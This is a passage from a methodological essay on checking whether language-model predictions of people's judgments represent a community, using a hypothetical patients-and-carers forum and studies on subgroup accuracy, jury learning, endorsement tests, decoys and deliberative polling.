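| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The last column matters because people's consistency limits accuracy, and some groups are less consistent than others. With interview and survey answers, the gap in accuracy by ideology was about as large as the gap in consistency. But the two gaps could involve different groups, since each is only the difference between the best group and the worst. The forum should compare accuracy with consistency one group at a time.

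Richer material did not narrow every gap. For religious attendance, the gap grew from 2.7 points to 3.9. Even so, the richer simulations must have been more accurate for every attendance group. Their overall accuracy was 72.8%, so no group could be below 68.9%, while the demographic simulations' overall accuracy was 60.4%, so no group could be above 63.1%. If the moderators looked only at the gap, they might reject a model that was more accurate for every attendance group.

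Combining different kinds of cases can also hide problems. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six models rate 150 items from six sets of tasks. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average rating of the six models had a reliability of 0.94 across all items, but only 0.63 for open-ended conversations and 0.57 for summaries. The high overall figure came largely from the sets where the models agreed closely.

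The same study compared raters by gender. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with the models was almost the same for women (0.83) and men (0.84). On a 0–10 scale, it was 0.81 for women and 0.75 for men. The raters were six women and six men, all graduate students, so these figures are weak evidence about women and men in general. They do show that an apparent gap between groups can depend on the rating scale, so the moderators should check whether a gap persists on another scale before attributing it to the model.

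### Choosing whose judgments count

Even if a model predicts the carers' judgments accurately, someone still has to decide how much weight to give them. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, made that decision explicit for software that detects toxic comments. Standard software learns one rating per comment, which tends to follow the largest group of raters. Their software predicts how each rater would judge a new comment. A moderator then chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men. The software draws many juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the median of these averages.

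The jury software was trained on ratings from 17,280 people, who had scored comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). On new comments, the standard software was off by an average of 0.83 points for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. The jury software reduced these errors to 0.62 and 0.65, almost eliminating the gap between the two groups. Across all raters, the error fell from 0.90 to 0.61. A version that used the raters' groups but not their individual histories had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals.

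Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to choose juries. On average, 74% of a comment's raters in the data set were White. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times the share they had among those raters, and their juries changed 14% of the software's classifications.

A random jury of 12 forum members would include about two carers. If the moderators gave carers six seats, expected approval of the dizziness reply would fall from 70% to 49%, narrowly reversing the majority. With five seats, expected approval would be 54%. The predictions about patients and carers are the same in each case. The moderators can't use an accuracy score to decide how many seats carers should have, so they need to publish the jury's composition with the verdict. Gordon and colleagues' software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision, which would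 show members how much the verdict depends on the jury's composition.

### What outsiders think a group thinks

A model may reproduce what outsiders believe about a group instead of what its members believe. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested this in studies of 16 identities in the United States, with 3,200 participants. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as if they belonged to a different group. The researchers compared both sets of answers with those of four models from 2023.

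When the models answered questions about daily life and politics as a non-binary person or a person with impaired vision, their answers were often closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the answers of real members of those groups. In one answer about immigration, a model playing a person with impaired vision mentioned being unable to see the US–Mexican border. The models' answers also varied less than those of real members. These effects were weakest when the task was to judge or rewrite a message, and such tasks are closer to what the forum needs.

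The researchers expect the problem to persist in newer models that learn mainly from online text, because the text rarely identifies its author's background. But information about individuals can help. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a paragraph each participant had written about themselves, its answers matched a purely demographic prediction more often than they matched the participant's own answers, by 15.6 points. When it was given interview and survey answers, its answers matched the participant's more often than the demographic prediction, by 3.6 points.

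The forum could run the test by asking some patients to guess how carers would judge ten replies, then asking carers to judge the same replies. If the model's predictions for carers are closer to the patients' guesses than to the carers' own judgments, the model has probably learned a stereotype. The same test works for a whole community if people outside the forum supply the guesses.

### A paid panel is not the forum

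Kumar and colleagues wanted members of each Reddit community to compare replies but couldn't recruit enough of them. Instead, they used Prolific, a service that supplies paid research participants, to find people who resembled the members. For AskWomen, for instance, they recruited women who were active on Reddit. Of all the raters, 58% had at least occasionally used the community whose replies they judged. The researchers asked non-members to spend five to ten minutes reading its posts. The raters then guessed which reply would get more upvotes, so the results partly measure outsiders' impressions of the community.

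A panel recruited to match a population can still have too few people from some groups and too many from others. Park and colleagues set quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party, but only 2.3% of their participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%, and 35.3% were Democrats, against a target of 27.0%.

If carers made up 5% of a panel instead of 15%, its approval rate for the dizziness reply would be 76% instead of 70%. The moderators could correct this by weighting the answers, counting each carer three times and each patient about 0.9 times. In the Stanford sample, each of the 24 or so people without a high school diploma would have to be counted nearly five times, so a few unusual answers could noticeably shift the result. Weighting also assumes that the carers on the panel think like the carers on the forum. It can't make up for experience that paid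 participants lack, such as months of reading the assistant's replies.

### What 30 members can show

A random sample of 200 forum members would include about 30 carers. Suppose each member judges one reply, and the model is right about 24 of the 30 carers and 145 of the 170 patients:

| Group | Judged correctly | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 carers | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| 170 patients | 85% | 79% to 90% |

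The model could be about 21 points less accurate for carers than for patients, or 10 points more accurate, so this sample does not show that it is equally accurate for both groups.

Comparing many small groups creates the opposite risk. If the model is right about 80% of members in each of six groups, and the moderators sample 30 members from each, the best and worst groups will differ by about 18 points on average by chance alone. To check whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, the moderators can shuffle the group labels many times and measure the gap each time. Park and colleagues did this for personality and the economic games, and most of their gaps were within the range that shuffling produced.

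To estimate accuracy for carers to within five points, the moderators would need about 250 of them. A random sample of the whole forum would have to include more than 1,600 members to provide that many. Inviting extra carers at random would require fewer participants. The moderators would then report the carers' results separately and reduce their weight when calculating the figure for the whole forum.

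## Asking stakeholders whether they endorse the predicted verdicts

In an endorsement test, the moderators show a member the predicted verdict, perhaps with the model's reasons, and ask whether she accepts it as hers or as the forum's. Seeing the prediction can influence her answer. Held-out judgments avoid this problem because the people who gave them did not know what the model had predicted.

Suppose the model predicts that the woman with the blood-pressure tablets would approve of the assistant's reply. In a held-out test, she has already said she disapproves, so the moderators count the prediction as an error. In an endorsement test, she reads that she would probably approve because the reply followed the rule about treatment and gave her someone to call. She may object, but she may also agree, and the moderators would record the same answer whether she recognised her own view, was persuaded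 by the reasons, or found agreeing easier than arguing.

### Whose verdict, and when to show it

The moderators first have to decide whether to ask members about their own verdict or the forum's. If they ask members whether "approve" is their own verdict on the dizziness reply, 70% can honestly say yes. If they ask whether it is the forum's verdict, all 10,000 can honestly say yes, including the 3,000 who disapprove but know they are outnumbered. An acceptance rate of 85% would be suspiciously high for the first question and rather low for the second.

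The second question also requires members to know what other members think. In the follow-up to Strimling and colleagues' study of everyday norms, models estimated average ratings better than the average person did. A member who rejects a prediction about the forum may therefore be wrong about what other members think.

The most important choice is when to show members the prediction. If members judge the reply first, the moderators get an ordinary held-out judgment, and can then show them the prediction and see who changes their answer. Once members have seen the prediction, nobody can find out what they would have said without it.

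The people who supplied the original evidence are best placed to notice that the model has misinterpreted them. People who didn't supply any are better for testing whether a verdict fits the wider community, since they have no contribution to defend. Showing members the reasons for a verdict lets them correct the model's reasoning, but those reasons could also persuade them to accept a verdict they would otherwise reject.

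### New people and the statements they liked

In their abortion survey, Fish and colleagues used a procedure that turned the views of 100 participants into five statements, each intended to represent a fifth of the population. They then tested the statements on another 100 US residents, who rated them alongside five from a baseline list, in random order. GPT-4o had written the baseline list in one go after reading the first group's answers, without the procedure's steps for ensuring fair representation.

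The researchers assigned each new participant to one statement from each list, and counted how well people felt their assigned statement captured their view:

| Rating of the assigned statement | Procedure's list | Baseline list |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" (6) | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" (5) | 30 people | 28 people |
| Below "well" (0 to 2) | 1 person | 3 people |
| Average | 5.31 | 5.15 |

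So 84% felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by the procedure's list, and 78% by the baseline.

Nobody predicted which statement would suit which new participant, so the 84% is not the share of people who accepted a prediction about themselves. The researchers assigned participants to statements afterwards, using the participants' own ratings. Of the assignments that put 20 people on each statement, they chose the one with the highest average rating. Across all ten statements and all participants, the average rating was only 2.74.

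This kind of matching can produce a high figure even when ratings are random. Suppose people rate statements at random and give each one a 5 or 6 a quarter of the time. The chance that someone likes none of five statements is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The other 76% like at least one, and with 20 places per statement there is typically room to assign each of them one they like. The list would then "represent" about 76% of people excellently or exceptionally, even though it had nothing to do with anyone's opinions. The real ratings were far from random, since the people assigned to the anti-abortion statement were very critical of the statements supporting abortion rights, but the 84% still has to be interpreted with the effect of matching in mind.

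The matching does suit the researchers' purpose, which was to learn whether five statements could divide a population into equal groups that each feel well represented. For these 100 people, the statements largely did. To test predictions about individuals, the researchers would have had to collect each new participant's written views and have GPT-4o use them to choose her statement before asking her to rate it.

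The baseline got the same advantage from matching, so comparing the two lists is fairer than using the 84% alone. The procedure's list represented six more people well than the baseline's did. How easily chance could explain that difference depends on how many people were well represented by only one of the lists. If six people were well represented only by the procedure's list and none only by the baseline's, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If the numbers were 12 and six, it would do so about a quarter of the time. The totals fit both cases, but anyone can find the actual split in the public individual ratings.

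GPT-4o had read the participants' answers before writing the baseline, so the comparison doesn't show how much those answers helped. One way to find out would be to apply the same matching to the first participants' ratings of the five example statements in the first survey, which GPT-4o wrote before anybody had answered. The score would come from a different sample of people, though.

People also accept broad statements more readily. Three of the procedure's five statements say nearly the same thing, that abortion should be legal and a private decision. That share is about right, because roughly 60 of the first 100 participants preferred an example statement of this kind. But around eight preferred the example that allowed abortion in the first trimester and restricted it afterwards, and none of the five statements takes that position.

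Fish and colleagues also looked for groups with a legitimate complaint, in which everyone rated some statement on the other list at or above a certain level and rated their own assigned statement below that level. A group of 20 would have been large enough to deserve its own statement. The largest group they found had five people for the procedure's list and nine for the baseline. The five preferred a statement calling for a total ban.

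For important decisions, the researchers suggest a stricter version in which participants propose rival statements and everyone votes on those too. The list would stand only if no rival attracted a large enough group. This version is harder to pass than a test of simple acceptance, because people who find a statement tolerable can still vote for a rival they prefer.

Studies that copy this design should also check that participants answer the questions themselves, because if someone uses a chatbot, the endorsement may come from the same model that made the prediction. The researchers recruited 110 people for the second survey and discarded five submissions that they suspected a language model had written.

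### Choosing between two models of oneself

Lee and colleagues had the food charity's stakeholders inspect both their trained models and the scoring rules they had written themselves before choosing between the two.

To keep the choice fair, the researchers had participants judge the 50 new pairs of recipients before they saw either model's predictions. The researchers then labelled the models "X" and "Y", put their scores on a common scale and drew graphs of how much weight each gave to factors such as travel time and poverty. For every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant, they worked out on paper how each model had reached its answer. Participants learned which model was which only after choosing.

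The shelter director was one of five who chose their own rule. The other four chose theirs because it weighed the factors better, while their trained models had learned things they disagreed with. A model might, for example, give steadily more weight to larger organisations.

The researchers would not have learned this from an accuracy score. A model can match most of someone's choices while relying on a factor she thinks irrelevant, if that factor seldom decides the outcome or tends to accompany one she cares about. She can see the mistake in the graph, and it could matter a good deal when the charity starts working with much larger organisations.

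The sessions included figures on how well the models' predictions agreed, which may have influenced some participants. More importantly, both models were meant to describe the same participant, so her choosing one doesn't show that she would have rejected a model of someone else. The researchers could have added a third model, trained on another stakeholder's answers. If many participants had picked it, the other choices would have been much weaker evidence of endorsement.

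### Principles rated alone and side by side

*Beyond Preferences* shows how much endorsement can depend on what people have to compare. It tested two lists of ten principles for AI behaviour. A model wrote one list from people's reasons for preferring certain replies and their general statements of what they wanted from AI. The other list came from the preferences alone.

Fifty participants each saw six principles, three from each list, and rated their agreement with each out of 5. Another 51 saw both lists in full and chose between them.

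| Question | List with reasons and values | List from preferences alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average personal agreement with single principles | 4.44 | 4.57 |
| Participants who personally preferred the whole list | 41 | 10 |

The list that won easily in the second survey had scored slightly lower in the first, though the difference was well within the margin of error. If the researchers had only asked people whether they agreed with each principle, they could have reported strong support for either list.

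Their explanation is that the quality of a list depends on more than the quality of each principle in it. The participants' comments support this. One praised the winning list as the only one that dealt with false or harmful information, and all 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came with a preference for that list. Someone who sees one principle at a time can't notice what the list is missing. But the ratings were also so close to the top of the scale that there was little room for any difference to appear. The two surveys differed in both the question they asked and how much people saw, so we can't tell from them how much each of these differences contributed.

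The participants also said which list they would prefer for governing AI across the US population, and 40 of the 51 chose the same winner. The total was about the same whether people answered for themselves or for the country. The difference could be larger for the forum's carers, who may know that their own verdict differs from the majority's.

*Beyond Preferences* describes its lists of principles as candidates that stakeholders still need to discuss and ratify. The software scored the principles by how well they predicted preferences or how typical they were of people's statements. Those scores do not show that people endorse the principles, because the people who supplied the data had never seen them.

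For the changes to OpenAI's Model Spec that researchers proposed by hand, a reasoning model read participants' written justifications and judged whether they supported the intent behind each change, contradicted it or were irrelevant to it. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants, so it admits that it may have misread what they meant. It says that finding out would require asking people about both the change and its effects on the model's behaviour.

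Whether people endorse a rule is a separate question from whether they endorse the replies it produces. Forum members might endorse a new rule that the assistant should "answer directly when the risk is low" but feel differently about a reply that follows from it, in which the assistant tells a woman that she can skip a dose. A test of whether people endorse a rule should therefore include some of these replies.

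### People defend positions they did not take

The main objection to asking people whether they endorse predicted verdicts is that they will accept, and even argue for, moral views opposite to their own. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) showed this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, using a trick from stage magic. They stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some participants rated general principles, and others rated statements on issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

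The questionnaire sat on a clipboard with a patch of glue on the back. When participants turned the first page over, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the glue, exposing reversed versions underneath. When they turned back to that page, their ratings were unchanged, so someone who had strongly agreed that governments should not monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should. The researchers asked participants to read out three statements, two of them reversed, and explain their ratings.

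Participants corrected, or later claimed to have noticed something wrong with, 47% of the reversals. They accepted the rest, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three raters who didn't know the original answers then read transcripts of the explanations. By their unanimous judgment, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

The reversals that participants accepted moved their apparent positions by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so the original opinions were not lukewarm. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when they felt strongly about the statement, but they still missed 31% of reversals at the extreme ends of the scale. People who described their moral convictions as strong in general were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else, so the forum could not solve the problem by inviting only members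 with firm principles.

The effect also occurs outside morality. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* lists earlier experiments on faces, consumer choices and political preferences in which many people failed to notice that researchers had altered their stated preferences.

Participants in the park experiment believed the answers they saw were their own from minutes before, so they had good reason to trust them. A forum member who knows she is reading a model's guess has more reason to doubt it. On the other hand, most participants had probably come across the issues in the news, while few members have thought about how an assistant should handle a missed dose. The moderators therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how many members would accept a wrong prediction. The experiment does show that the number could be large, and that a member's fluent defence of a verdict is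 weak evidence that she held it before.

### When a suggestion changes the answer

A prediction can also influence members who have not yet judged a reply, by giving them an answer to start from. Psychologists call this anchoring. Suppose that 70% of members would approve of the dizziness reply without any prompting, and that 40% of those who would otherwise disagree with a suggested verdict go along with it:

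| What members see before judging | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 70% | 30% |
| "You would probably approve" | 82% | 18% |
| "You would probably disapprove" | 42% | 58% |

The wrong prediction reverses the majority and then appears to be right about 58% of members. A moderator who looked only at the last row would conclude that the model had predicted the forum's judgment correctly.

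This can also distort later tests. If the moderators save time by having members confirm or correct the model's suggestions, and then use those answers to score the model, its measured accuracy on this reply will be 82% instead of 70%. That score is as misleading as one produced by the usual kind of leakage, where the model has had access to the answers, because here the model's prediction has influenced the answers used to score it.

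The moderators can measure how much a suggested verdict influences members by choosing some members at random to judge without one. They should use only those members' answers as held-out judgments. Telling members to ignore the suggestion is not enough, because they may not know that it has influenced them.

### Decoys

A decoy verdict is a deliberately wrong or generic verdict that the moderators present in the same way as a real prediction. The rate at which members accept decoys measures how readily they accept whatever they see. If 80% accept the model's prediction and 60% accept a decoy, only the 20-point difference is evidence for the prediction.

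When the decoy is the opposite verdict, the moderators can also estimate how many members would accept either one. If every member accepts at least one of the two verdicts, the acceptance rates add up to 140% because 40% of members would accept both. Another 40% would accept only the prediction, and 20% only the decoy, so members whose answers depend on the verdict favor the prediction by two to one. If the others would have split the same way without a suggestion, about 67% of the forum approves, not 80%.

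Members should not see both versions for the same reply, because the contradiction would reveal the test. The moderators can assign the versions at random. With 200 members per version, the margin of error on the 20-point difference is about ±9 points. With 50 per version, it is about ±18, which barely rules out a difference of zero.

The choice of decoy determines what the difference means:

| Decoy | What a clear preference for the prediction suggests |
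|---|---|
| The opposite verdict | The prediction is on the right side |
| The verdict predicted for a different member | The model has captured something about this member |
| The verdict predicted for the nurses' forum | The model has captured something about this community |
| The verdict predicted with no community named | What members said has improved the prediction |

The last three work only for replies where the two predictions differ. Those replies may be a small and unusual part of the total, so the moderators should report how many there were.

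An absurd decoy would make any model look good. If the decoy is that the assistant should have called the police, almost everyone will reject it, and a difference of 75 points will be little evidence that the model predicts well. If the real prediction comes with a thoughtful paragraph of reasons and the decoy with a clumsy sentence, members may be choosing the better writing. The same model should write the reasons for both, at the same length. Members should also have an easy way to answer "neither" or "I have no view". With those options, the calculation that recovered the 67% no longer holds, but the moderators can still compare the acceptance rates.

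Decoys involve a mild deception, which could reduce members' trust in the moderators. The moderators can avoid most of the deception by telling members in advance that some of the verdicts are deliberately wrong. This warning may make members more critical, but it applies equally to predictions and decoys. Hall and colleagues explained their trick to everyone at the end. The moderators should likewise tell members which verdicts were decoys, so that nobody keeps a view they picked up from one.

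The tests by Fish and colleagues, by Lee and colleagues and in *Beyond Preferences* all lacked a deliberately wrong option. The two that compared lists gave people a serious alternative, which controls for people's general tendency to agree. But both alternatives were real attempts at the same task, so a small lead over them could mean either that both lists in a test were good or that people would have accepted almost anything.

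### What endorsement can add

If members are going to look at a reply anyway, asking for their verdict before showing them the prediction takes almost no extra effort. Also asking whether they endorse the prediction is worth the trouble when moderators can learn something from the answers that they can't learn from a plain verdict.

Asking members whether they endorse a predicted verdict and the reason given for it can reveal that the model has misread a principle. Suppose the model correctly predicts that most members approve of the dizziness reply, but gives as its reason that the assistant "must not discuss medication". The members' actual rule only stops the assistant from telling anyone to start, stop or change a treatment. The prediction would still pass a held-out test, but a member who reads the reason can point out the mistake before the model applies the wrong rule to a case in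 which the assistant refuses to say what the common side effects are. To test whether members notice such errors, the moderators can attach a wrong reason to some correct verdicts and see how many members object.

Asking people whether they endorse a verdict can also reveal that they have changed their minds after reflection. One volunteer in the food-charity study had sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones. When she wrote down her rule, she decided that size should not matter, and she then answered new comparisons to retrain her model. A model that ignored size would have scored worse against her first answers, even though it matched her considered view.

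A change like hers is hard to distinguish from mere compliance. To tell them apart, the moderators could randomly split 200 members who disapproved of the dizziness reply into two groups. One group would read the prediction that they would approve on reflection, along with the pharmacist's explanation of why skipping a dose can be safer than risking a fall and why that decision still needs a professional. The other group would read nothing. A week later, both groups would judge the reply again without being shown the prediction.

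If 35 people in the first group now approve and 20 in the second, ordinary inconsistency and other events that week account for 20 of the changes in each group. The other 15 people in the first group changed their answers because of what they read. A third group, given equally fluent but irrelevant reasons, would show whether the pharmacist's argument mattered or any confident paragraph would have had the same effect. Even a lasting change shows only what members think after hearing this argument, and a pharmacist with a different emphasis might have moved them the other way.

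## What agreement with ratings can and cannot show about representation

Suppose the forum's model has passed every check so far, and its predicted approval rates on withheld replies are within five points of members' answers, for both patients and carers. It now predicts that 70% of members would approve if the assistant declined to say whether someone can skip a dose. The moderators want to make this a rule because, they say, the community wants it. The model's accuracy supports the prediction that about 70% would approve, but it isn't evidence that the community wants the rule.

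Kane (2013), writing about educational testing in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validity as a property of how people interpret and use a score. Anyone who wants to use a score first sets out every inference between the test taker's answers and the decision, then looks for evidence for each one. A high mark in a written driving test may show that someone knows the road signs, but an examiner who issued licences on that basis would also be assuming that people who know the signs can control a car. By Kane's criteria, an argument is weak if it leaves out an inference or relies on a doubtful one.

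### From ratings to a rule

The forum's argument needs at least four inferences:

| Inference | How it can fail | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A member's rating expresses her view of the reply | She has no view, or takes "approve" to mean "polite" | Repeated and reworded questions, interviews |
| Accuracy on the tested replies carries over to new ones | The new replies raise an unfamiliar issue | A test on a random sample of the replies the model will judge |
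| The panel's answers match those of the whole forum | Carers rarely join panels | Random invitations, with a check on who accepts |
| Predicted approval justifies a rule | Members like the reply but not the rule, or never agreed to be governed this way | Members' decisions about the rule and about who may make it |

A held-out test mainly supports the claim that accuracy carries over to new replies, and provides almost no support for the rule. A rule against saying whether to skip a dose would also apply when a member asks whether she can skip her hay-fever tablet on a rainy day, and most members might want a straight answer to that. Approval also doesn't show that members prefer a reply to its alternatives. If 70% approve of a referral to the pharmacist, 85% might approve of a referral that also explains the risks of stopping suddenly. Someone also has to decide whether 70% is enough, since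 the rule will apply to the other 3,000 members too.

How much the moderators have to prove depends on how they use the model. To pick out replies for members to discuss, they need evidence that replies with low predicted approval tend to get low approval. It hardly matters whether a predicted 70% is really 60%. To announce that the community would approve, they also have to show that the ratings express members' views and that the panel resembles the forum, and to justify the rule they have to make the whole argument.

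### Accurate predictions and wrong comparisons

Behavioural scientists sometimes show that a model's answers match people's in one study, then use the model without people in a related study. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this approach heuristic, because a match in one study gives no statistical guarantee for the next.

Matches with known results can be especially misleading. In a project that Hullman and colleagues cite, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published experiments, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If the forum's moderators tested their model only on pairs of replies where members had a clear favourite, they would not learn whether it also predicts favourites where members have none.

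Part of the remedy is to define the cases in advance. The moderators could list all 1,000 of last month's replies, draw 100 at random and ask members to judge those. The model's accuracy on the 100 would be a fair estimate of its accuracy on the full list, even if some of the replies had been in its training data. The estimate would not cover next month's replies, because they are not on the list.

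Even high accuracy on the right cases does not make every conclusion from the predictions safe. Suppose the moderators want to know whether members prefer replies that include a pharmacist's number. Half of the replies include one, and the model gets 90% of individual verdicts right on both kinds:

| Replies | True approval | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|
| With a pharmacist's number | 70% | 80% |
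| Without a number | 60% | 50% |
| All | 65% | 65% |

The overall rate is exactly right, but the number appears to raise approval by 30 points when the true increase is ten, because the model's errors depend on the feature the moderators are studying. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation with the same problem, in which labels with 90% accuracy led to an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

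Nobody can rule out such errors without comparing the predictions with human answers. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend correcting the predictions with a human sample when testing hypotheses, and keeping uncorrected simulations for exploration. Their argument is about statistical estimates, so it applies to the forum's approval rates and comparisons. It doesn't cover whether the ratings were the right thing to predict.

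### Ratings with no view behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who scored the same exchange three times. In the exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the AI greeted the user and offered to help. She gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. A model that predicted 53 would match her average, but that average probably doesn't reflect an opinion she holds. Another rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

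The researchers classified 44 cases in which a rater had given identical exchanges clearly different scores. In 25 cases, the researchers judged that the content offered no plausible basis for a preference. In 14, the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. The researchers had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. In that data set, raters gave similar scores to both exchanges in about 80% of the near-identical pairs they rated.

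Unlike a greeting, the dizziness reply gives members something to weigh. But many would form a view only when asked, in a few seconds and with no pharmacist to consult. A model that predicts their answers accurately has captured how they react under those conditions. A higher accuracy score cannot show whether the forum wants its assistant to follow those reactions, because that is a question about the ratings themselves.

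### What people think after a weekend of discussion

One response is to check predictions against what members think after they have had time to consider information and arguments from both sides. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to measure this. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the method's aim as revealing what a representative sample of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply.

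*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on 526 registered US voters who spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals. They answered a questionnaire before they saw any material. They then received briefings that advisers with opposing views had checked for balance, discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13, and put questions to panels of competing experts. At the end they answered the same questionnaire again in private. A control group of 844 people also answered it twice, without the briefings or discussions.

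Republican support for cutting the number of refugees who settle in the United States fell from 65% to 34%. Republican support for DACA, a programme that protects people whose parents brought them into the country illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61%. The control group's views changed very little. Among all participants, according to the magazine Ms., support for cutting refugee numbers fell from 37% to 22%.

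So a model that predicted the participants' first answers perfectly would have been 15 points too high for their considered ones. That is more than the 12-point average error Pew Research Center found in its digital twins. For a question like this one, whether the model is checked against first or considered answers can matter more than how good the model is.

Opinions don't shift this much on every question. The most striking changes were on immigration, while Republicans' average support for requiring zero-emission vehicles hardly moved (from 3.25 to 3.15 on a scale from 0 to 10). In a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, the share in favour among participants who took a side was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they read the materials and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. A quick survey would have been nearly as good a guide to that panel's overall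 view, although people may have switched sides in both directions without changing the totals much.

Figures on AI policy are less clear. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a deliberation in which 53.1% of participants changed their stance on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and 30.0% changed theirs on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. Some of them would have changed anyway, since people in the simulated-survey study gave a different answer about a fifth of the time after two weeks without discussion. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), support for a policy on AI assistants rose every time participants evaluated its clauses one by one. They may have understood the policy better, or just warmed to a document they had spent time on.

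### Simulating the discussion

If considered judgments are the standard, one could have a model simulate the discussion too. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried this with the Korean poll in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. For each of six recent models, they created 498 simulated citizens from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six.

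Across the six models, the share in favour of resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89% before the debate and from 31% to 49% after it. Every model therefore ended with a majority for halting construction, whereas the real panel had a majority for resuming it. The models' final shares were off by 10 to 29 points, while repeating the real panel's first result would have been off by about two.

The debates looked convincing, but a thoughtful transcript is weak evidence that a simulation has predicted what people would conclude after talking to each other. In similar debates on other Korean policy questions, the agents gave reasons, replied to one another and often changed sides. But when Jang and colleagues reran those debates so that no agent could see what the others had written, most models' groups ended in nearly the same place. In the reactor study, agents were less likely to accept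 an argument labeled as another participant's than the same argument with no source. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when the researchers presented the opposing argument as the agent's own earlier statement.

This was a single poll with thin profiles, and the researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning. The simulation also lacked the real event's moderators and expert sessions. Richer profiles might help, as they did in the simulated survey, but that claim needs to be tested against a real panel.

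### What a test against considered judgments would need

The forum could run a small test of this kind. The moderators would invite 200 members at random and ask them to judge 20 replies. They would save two sets of predictions, one for these first judgments and one for the members' judgments after deliberation. These members would then read a briefing approved by both supporters and critics of the assistant's caution, discuss it in small groups, question a pharmacist and a patients' advocate, and judge the replies again in private. A control group of another 200 members would judge the same replies twice without the discussion.

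The natural baseline is to predict no change. If approval of the dizziness reply falls from 70% to 45%, the baseline is off by 25 points, while a model that predicts 60% is off by 15. But a model that predicts large changes everywhere would do badly on questions like the Korean one, so the moderators should compare the average errors over all 20 replies.

Two hundred people is a small sample for this purpose. If 35% of them turn against the reply and 10% turn in favor of it, the margin of error on the net 25-point fall is about ±9 points. The true margin is wider because members of the same discussion group influence one another, so their answers are not independent.

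The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) describes a deliberative poll that the lab and Meta held in October 2023 on how chatbots should treat their users. It had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Researchers could test a model on the ratings from before and after deliberation, which come with control groups, but recent models may have trained on the published results. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll from October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. That poll dealt with a law on decision-making algorithms, so it is less useful for predicting judgments of a chatbot's replies.

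The moderators also have to decide when a judgment counts as considered. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that participants in the Dallas event were more likely to moderate their attitudes in the short run, and asks readers why people ultimately went back to their old views. If the forum's approval falls to 45% after the discussion and returns to 65% by the spring, members may have forgotten the pharmacist's explanation, or they may have thought about it further and rejected it. A follow-up survey can measure the return, but the moderators would still have to decide which judgment the assistant should follow.

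The objection that a quick rating question helps to create the view it records also applies to a briefing and a discussion. The case for considered judgments therefore has to be that people form them under better conditions, with balanced information and a chance to hear the other side. I see no way to measure whether the conditions are better with an accuracy score, and the moderators would have to defend their briefing to the members on its merits.

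### Authorisation and accountability

Someone can know exactly what a group wants and still have no right to act for it. In political theory, a representative usually has to be authorised, meaning that the people she represents gave her the right to act for them, and accountable, meaning that they can question, overrule or remove her afterwards. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) holds that neither is sufficient, and that a representative must also act in people's interests and respond to what they say. Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2010) treats representation as a claim someone makes about a group, which the group's members can accept or dispute.

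A model could predict all 10,000 members' verdicts perfectly and still have no authority to represent them. If the company that hosts the forum used the model to set the assistant's rules, chose which questions to put to it and told nobody, the members would have authorised nothing and could not object. An elected moderator who often misjudged what members want would have that authority, and they could vote her out. Accuracy and authority can therefore exist without each other, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

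Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, apply this reasoning to proposals to replace human participants with AI. They reviewed 16 papers and products that tested or promoted the idea. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale as a reason, eight mentioned lower costs, eight mentioned more diverse data, and six mentioned protecting participants from harm.

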